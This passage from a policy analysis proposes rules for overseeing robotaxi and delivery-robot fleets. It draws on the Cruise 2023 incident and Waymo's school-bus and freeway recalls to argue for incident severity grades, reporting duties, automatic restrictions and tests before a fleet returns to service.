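Morrison told the companies to focus on fixing the problem and said NHTSA would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He named no company, set no deadline for a fix and asked for no figures, so outsiders have little to measure progress against. Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). It is unclear what solutions the companies offered at the meetings.

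On 30 July NHTSA opened a public consultation on new federal guidance that will cover emergency crews, remote assistance and what to do after a crash. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the same package let the robotaxi company Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Members of Congress have also introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines and geofencing nationwide. Until a bill like this passes, a city outside California may have to negotiate these duties with each company.

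### What Cruise told regulators in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, and fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

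Pulling over after a minor crash is often right because it clears the lane. In this case, the Cruise car dragged a person as it pulled over, which made the injuries worse. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change the software. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) cited the dragging among the incidents behind California's emergency rules.

Cruise met officials the next day. The California DMV said the company had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to show the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered in some meetings. Staff who knew about the dragging hadn't mentioned it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

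The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Penalties followed in 2024: $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million from NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after Cruise admitted submitting a false report. These totaled about $2.1 million and probably mattered much less than the suspension. General Motors, which owned Cruise and had invested billions in it, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

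Even if Cruise's account of the meetings is true, a regulator shouldn't have to notice the most important fact in a video that keeps freezing. A permit can prevent this by requiring the company to hand over the complete recording as a file within 24 hours, along with a written list of everything the machine did until someone removed it. If the company later finds a mistake or omission, it should have another 24 hours to correct the record. The recording also has to continue after the collision, because California's requirement to keep at least 30 seconds of data from before a crash wouldn't by itself have preserved the dragging.

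Fleet-wide failures need a similar rule. After the blackout, San Francisco had to wait about ten weeks for a hearing at which it could question Waymo, though nobody has accused the company of lying about it. A company could give the city a rough count of stoppages within a day, then list the place, start time and end time of each within a week. A bill in Congress would make companies publish data on unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles, according to SFCTA.

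### Checking that the correction worked

Companies often explain an incident by its last step, such as a camera that missed a glass wall. Investigators should also ask why nothing caught the mistake and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. In the blackout, for instance, the cause worth correcting was that requests could grow with the fleet and the size of the outage, but the number of people answering them could not. The dark signals alone don't adequately explain the incident, because Waymo's cars had handled smaller outages well.

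Waymo's problem with school buses shows why a case should stay open after the company installs a fix. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and it had updated the whole fleet by November. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA later opened an investigation into the recall because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix.

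How long an official should wait before closing a case depends on how often the situation arises. In about three days, delivery robots at a busy kerb ramp could complete the 299 faultless trials suggested for site tests. A robotaxi that rarely meets a school bus might take months, so the company should stage extra tests, and the case should stay open in the meantime.

### Small incidents and complaints

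Most incidents will be too small for an investigation. Suppose a father with a pushchair has to step into the road because a robot is blocking the footway. He is annoyed and in a hurry, and the robot will be gone in a minute.

The caller first needs to know which robot it was. Besides a Braille sign like the one Los Angeles requires, every robot should carry a large number on each side, with the city's complaint line next to it. The caller may not have a hand free to write the number down, so the time and place should be enough, since the company's location records will show which robot was there. If several companies work in the area, the city should find out which one is responsible.

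The city's non-emergency line is the best place for complaints because the city then has its own count of them. The father should get a reference number the same day, and the company should save the robot's video at once. Within ten working days, the company should tell him what the video shows and what the company will change, or why it won't change anything. If the robot damaged the pushchair, a small claim like this could be paid right away, without an argument about liability.

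A brief answer to a complaint takes little time when the records are searchable, though companies may find it excessive when a robot only stood still for 40 seconds. If a company receives too many complaints to answer, it has a problem that the city should know about.

If the father disagrees with the answer, he should have 30 days to appeal to a city official other than the one who approved the service. The official would watch the video and decide within a month. If the father sees the video too, other people's faces would be blurred. A city could publish the results every quarter without names. Clusters of complaints should prompt an inspection even if each complaint is trivial, as the reports in Chicago could have done.

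### Severity grades

An agreed severity scale lets officials act without debating every case from the start. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department logged about 50 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The department separated cars that stopped in the way, for example outside a fire station, from cars that drove into an operation or nearly hit crews or equipment. The scale below makes a similar distinction. Unlike the incident grades in ARC, the scheme for care-home robots, it also covers obstruction and fleet-wide failures.

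| Grade | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuisance | Someone has to step aside, or a machine stops briefly without blocking anything important | The company logs it and answers any complaint |
| 2. Obstruction | A machine blocks a kerb ramp that someone needs, or stays in a traffic lane, crossing or bus stop beyond the time limit | A fixed charge; three at one place in a month close that place to the fleet |
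| 3. Danger | A minor injury or near miss, a person left in traffic, a delayed emergency vehicle, or 20 machines stuck at once | The company stops using the route, area or function involved that day, until it passes a new test |
| 4. Serious harm | A death, or an injury that needs medical treatment | All machines with the same software avoid similar situations until an official has seen the evidence and accepted the explanation |

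A permit holder that withholds evidence or gives a false account should have its whole permit suspended, however minor the incident, because none of the other consequences work if officials can't trust the record.

The grade should reflect the danger as well as the outcome. Someone forced into traffic in a wheelchair has been in danger even if every driver stops. An official with no stake in the service should assign a provisional grade the same day, based on the most serious credible account, and revise it after watching the video. Under this rule, Emily Ackerman's complaint in Pittsburgh would have started at grade 3, regardless of what Starship said the next day.

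The Grade 4 restriction could be unfair to a company whose car was hit while stopped at a red light. It could also replace autonomous vehicles with human drivers who are less safe. The official should therefore be able to lift the restriction within hours if the video shows that the machine didn't contribute to the harm.

The March draft of SB 1246 offers a model for the charges. It would have let a city charge $1,000 for a drivable car that blocked the way for more than five minutes, $5,000 for any car that did so for more than 30, and $10,000 for one that interfered with an emergency. If all of the nearly 1,600 stoppages in the blackout had lasted more than five minutes, the charges would have totaled about $1.6 million or more. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the actual total, because the company hasn't disclosed how long the stoppages lasted. The final law is narrower. Its threshold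 for blocking emergency crews is 30 minutes, so it could cover the ambulance that was delayed 40 minutes but not one delayed 25.

San Francisco couldn't impose these grades today, because the state controls Waymo's permits. The city could still grade each incident and send the results to the DMV, which can restrict the fleet. Many cities could write the grades into their permits for delivery robots.

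## Monitoring, restriction and return to service

An approval covers the fleet as it was when an official signed it, and fleets change quickly. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and its November recalls covered 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo still has about 70 remote assistants on duty, each now serves about 64 cars instead of 43. Waymo may well have hired more, but a city would have to ask the company to find out.

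Software updates can also change how a car behaves on streets where it already operates. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, so the software could treat a car that had stopped for one as an obstruction and move it on. City tests in July would not have covered the software running in September.

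### What to collect

NACTO, the association of city transport officials, recommends that cities ask robotaxi companies for at least a service map, the number of cars, incident reports, the start and end of trips, and miles driven with and without passengers. NACTO expects companies to withhold most of this data unless a permit requires them to share it. According to the California DMV, the state's April 2026 rules add system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking to what companies must report to the state. The intervals below are proposals.

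| What to collect | How often | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, by area and software version | Monthly | An easy mile counts as much as a hard one |
| Collisions | Within 24 hours, with monthly totals | The count rises with the fleet even if each car drives better |
| Unplanned stops over two minutes | Weekly for three months, then monthly | An average hides a night when many cars stopped at once |
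| Retrievals | Monthly | A company can lower the count by leaving machines stuck for longer |
| Hard braking | Weekly after an update, otherwise monthly | Some hard stops prevent a collision |
| Blocked ramps, crossings and emergency crews | Within 24 hours for emergencies, otherwise monthly | The company may not notice that a robot is in somebody's way |
| Complaints | Monthly, from the city's own line | People complain less if they don't know whom to call |

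Most of the other figures are hard to interpret without the distance driven. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California this year up to 19 November. Without each company's mileage, that share mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet.

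Companies can send much of this data through the Mobility Data Specification, a shared format from the Open Mobility Foundation. The format has standard fields for each vehicle's status, location and route, so a city can read every company's records with the same program. If a car's record shows that it stopped at a junction at 6:02 p.m. and moved at 6:19, the city can count a 17-minute stop without waiting for a report. A companion format, the Curb Data Specification, covers who used which kerb space and for how long. Cities can also use these formats to send companies their kerb rules, and could add work zones and emergency areas that cars must avoid.

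Neither format includes personally identifiable information, according to NACTO. But trips that start outside the same house every morning could still identify someone, so a city should delete exact routes once it has calculated the totals it needs.

A city that can't demand data from robotaxi operators can still collect some itself. NACTO suggests summarising calls to 311, using existing video to count robotaxis, and adding a robotaxi checkbox to the police crash form. These sources would show many blocked streets but not the miles driven, so the city couldn't calculate incidents per mile.

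### Redacted reports

San Francisco can't read much of what robotaxi companies report. Since January 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission has required the companies to report their mileage, collisions, complaints, citations and stoppages in more detail. In September 2025, the county transport authority (SFCTA) complained that the first of these reports were heavily redacted because the companies had asked for confidential treatment. The Commission listed such requests as "under review", some for more than three years. The requests aren't public either, so the city can't answer the companies' arguments for confidentiality.

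The Commission has a similar history with ride-hailing companies. SFCTA reports that over five years the Commission consistently ruled in favour of disclosing the companies' data, but had published only one year of their reports.

There are several good arguments for confidentiality. Trip records can reveal where a passenger lives or which clinic they visit. A competitor could use figures on demand by street and hour to decide where to launch. Headlines about raw counts can be unfair, as the Los Angeles figures show, and staff who fear such headlines may classify fewer events as incidents. But these arguments are weak for monthly citywide totals, and Waymo already publishes its driverless mileage in San Francisco on its safety page.

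A permit could therefore make monthly totals public from the start and reserve trip records and video for the regulator and officials investigating an incident. Detailed demand figures could come out after six months, when they would help a competitor less. A company that wanted to redact anything else would have to give a public reason for each item. If the regulator didn't rule within 60 days, the item would become public, because without a deadline a company can keep data secret for years just by asking. Companies might object that an overworked regulator could release a real trade secret by missing the deadline, so the permit could allow one extension.

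### Waymo's freeway case

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned about closures and responded to them.

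On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. These dates come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo car with his fiancée during one of the May incidents, told CBS News that it sped up in a construction zone with police in the distance and that he thought they were going to die.

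The recall consisted of a report to the federal regulator and a software update for 3,871 vehicles, which Waymo installed between 16 and 29 June. Waymo owns all the cars, so no outside owners had to bring them in for the update. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) puts the Bay Area return around the end of July. Waymo expanded its California service area in August and added freeway rides in Austin in September.

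*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

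Waymo updated its software that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars drove into coned-off lanes.

On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and paid rides, after finding that they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with trained staff at the wheel. Waymo pointed out that the work zone incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and called them "largely isolated". But eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days, after a recall for much the same problem, look more like a pattern.

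Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes. On 30 November Waymo was still working on a remedy, and its cars were staying off freeways. The other concerns hand signals at junctions and followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

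### What the June correction was tested against

According to Waymo's June recall report, the new software should be better at recognising freeway work zones, giving them more weight against other hazards, and slowing the car down inside them. Waymo did not name a test or pass mark, and it left the field for the cause blank. In the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo had promised only to "enhance" performance around these zones. It may have tested the update thoroughly, but outsiders could not tell from the report whether the tests resembled the conditions the cars would meet in October.

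Elsewhere in the report, Waymo wrote that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. Correcting the first fault requires changing the cars' priorities, while correcting the second requires improving their recognition of work zones. Waymo didn't say how many of the seven cars in the Bay Area had each fault.

The correction may also have been too narrow. It improved a car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police can also slow traffic on an open road, and news accounts of the Interstate 280 incident don't mention roadworks. The fleet had also changed since June. The first recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, and the November recall also covers the sixth.

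The DMV says the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. To return to service, Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Asking for more than a fix for the last failure is sensible. But the DMV has not published how many tests it requires, what failure rate it will accept or when it will decide, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the evidence was good enough.

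### Targeted limits or full suspension

The freeway ban keeps vehicles out of a dangerous situation while the rest of the service continues. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, its speed or the weather it operates in. The right restriction depends on what went wrong.

| Limit | When it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Area or road type | The failures happen on a particular kind of road | Cars take other roads, which may have more pedestrians |
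| Hours | The danger follows a timetable, such as school hours | The same fault can appear at other times |
| Speed | The machine needs more time to react or would hit too hard | A slow car may itself be a hazard in fast traffic |
| Weather | Rain, snow or fog causes the failure | Conditions can change during a trip |
| Fleet size | Failures overwhelm remote staff or retrieval crews | Each remaining machine is as dangerous as before |
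| Full suspension | The cause is unknown and could appear anywhere, or officials can't trust the company's evidence | Everyone loses the service, including people it served well |

Freeways suit a targeted limit because a company can easily keep its cars off them and remote assistance helps less there. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins explains that communication delays become a big problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers about 100 feet a second, so if an assistant needs ten seconds to understand the scene, the car travels about 1,000 feet in that time.

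Waymo's good crash record also comes from ordinary streets, so the freeway failures are not a strong reason to suspend it there. The safety specialist Phil Koopman still expects the freeway ban to hurt Waymo's business, particularly at airports, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He welcomed the ban as firmer action than regulators had taken before.

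A limit on hours would have suited the school bus problem. After recording 19 violations, the school district in Austin asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Those hours are about a third of the day and include both rush hours, so the limit would have reduced service considerably. Keeping the cars off the bus routes at those times might have reduced it less, if the district could share the routes.

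Officials should also check that a limit is working. After Waymo's cars drove into floodwater, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. All affected cars had the interim update by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026). But in May Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. Either the limits were too loose or the cars did not reliably detect when the limits applied.

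Full suspension is right when a company withholds evidence, as the DMV believed Cruise had done in 2023, or can't reliably enforce a narrower limit. It is also easier to justify where people can take over the work immediately. For example, if a hospital's delivery robots start blocking corridors for unknown reasons, porters can carry the linen for a week.

### Triggers

Some restrictions should take effect automatically. This works when the triggering event is easy to count and hard to dispute, and when waiting would be more dangerous than pausing by mistake. A robotaxi permit could end freeway driving once three of the company's cars have entered closed lanes within 30 days. Other triggers could be a lapse in insurance, a monthly report more than five days late, or a failure to stop a machine when an official orders it.

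Under the three-car rule, Waymo would have had to leave the freeways by 5 November, six days before the DMV acted, and the three cars that entered closed lanes on 9 November would not have been there. A simple count is reasonable here because the cars share software and a single mistake could kill a road worker. However, it is easy to pick a number that works in hindsight, and a bigger fleet would reach three sooner.

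Other events need judgement, such as an injury that the machine may not have caused, or a recall in another city. SFCTA would leave all of its proposed demotions to the regulator's judgement. Officials may keep postponing a decision about a popular service, so the permit should require a written decision within two working days, even if it is to do nothing.

Rates vary by chance, so they need both kinds of trigger. Suppose that in a normal month a fleet makes 10,000 deliveries and blocks ten kerb ramps. If the blockages are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that each threshold will catch a real problem or raise a false alarm.

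| Blocked ramps in a month | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a doubled rate in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 45% | 84% |
| 20 or more | 4% | 53% |

Sixteen blocked ramps should therefore prompt an official to review the records, and twenty should automatically reduce the fleet. If the true rate has doubled, there is a 78% chance that the automatic limit takes effect within two months, and the official will probably have noticed sooner. The calculation assumes that blockages are independent, which would be false if the same mapping error caused several robots to block one ramp, but that is worth investigating anyway.

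### Software updates

California doesn't require approval for new software versions, so a city or site operator needs its own rules, which should sort updates by what they do.

| Change | Example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't affect movement | A new payment screen | Lists it in the monthly report |
| It changes behaviour in approved situations | How a robot detects people or ranks hazards | Gives ten working days' notice and repeats the related site tests |
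| It goes beyond what officials approved | A new generation of vehicle, freeways or night service | Applies for a new approval |
| It repairs an urgent danger | Cars are entering closed lanes | Limits the service, installs the repair and tells officials the same day, then passes a test within two weeks |

The company has to retest related behaviour as well as the feature it changed. For example, Waymo's cars didn't wait long enough for school buses, so a test of whether they delayed the buses might have shown excellent results.

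A strict approval rule could delay an urgent repair while an official is on holiday. Temporarily limiting where the cars drive can make the repair much less urgent. If a fault affects only freeway driving, for example, the operator can keep the cars off freeways while engineers test the repair. Such limits are less useful when a fault could cause danger anywhere. An officer may direct traffic at any junction, so if the cars respond wrongly to hand signals, the operator has to release a repair quickly or stop the whole service.

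Companies might label ordinary updates as urgent to avoid the notice period. The permit can prevent this by barring urgent repairs from adding new roads, higher speeds or longer hours. The company should also be able to reinstall the previous version, because a repair can cause new problems. For example, software that makes a car slow down near cones could also make it stop beside every parked paving truck.

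For less urgent changes, a company can install the new version on a tenth of its fleet and run both versions on the same streets for two weeks. Weather and traffic would then affect both groups about equally. If the updated cars brake hard or make long stops clearly more often than the others, the company would have a good reason to stop the rollout.

An update still needs to be tested after its operator says it works. In December 2025, Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the school bus update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Yet Austin's school district reported at least five violations after Waymo said it had issued a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The update is now under federal investigation, and Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations for passing school buses since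 March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### The test for returning to service

A company that wants a restriction lifted should first explain the cause well enough to reproduce the failure. For example, if engineers can make the old software enter a coned-off lane in a simulation, they can check whether the new software stays out. Engineers don't know what they have corrected until they can reproduce the failure.

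The company then has to show that the correction works in the situation where the system failed and in variants of it. For the delivery robot that passed under caution tape in Charlotte, the tester should use tape at the same height, lower tape, sagging tape and a plastic barrier at dusk. For a freeway closure, the variants would include fallen cones, a lorry that hides the closure, a closure missing from the map and a police car slowing traffic on an open road. An independent tester should keep some of these variants secret, as in the tests before opening.

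The number of trials needed depends on how often the machine failed before. Calculating that rate for Waymo requires knowing how many closures its cars passed correctly, which its recall reports apparently omit. If the cars met 500 closures during the 40 days in which the eleven incidents occurred, they failed about once in every 45. By the rule of three, about 136 closures without a failure would then show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. If they met 50,000, they failed about once in every 4,500, and the company would need nearly 14,000 closures without a failure. To test that many, it would have to rely mostly on simulation, supported by tests at real closures with staff at the wheel.

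A limited restart comes next, with few machines and staff ready to intervene. It has to include the situation that caused the restriction. Road crews often work at night, so a restart limited to sunny afternoons might show no problems because the cars rarely encountered road work. Waymo's freeway tests with staff at the wheel could provide this evidence if the company reports every intervention and how many closures the cars encountered.

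Before the restart, the approving body should set a review date and a minimum number of encounters with the hazard that must occur before the review can close. News reports on the November recall mention no closed-lane incidents between late June and 1 October. If there were none, Waymo's first correction would have passed a three-month review. Also requiring several thousand encounters with lane closures might have kept the review open into the autumn.

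The company should also be entitled to a decision by a deadline, because an official could otherwise leave a restriction in place indefinitely by never looking at the evidence. Fifteen working days after a complete application would be reasonable for a delivery fleet, and perhaps 60 for a robotaxi company. If the official misses the deadline, the company should be able to take the case to a more senior official, but the restriction should stay until somebody has examined the evidence.
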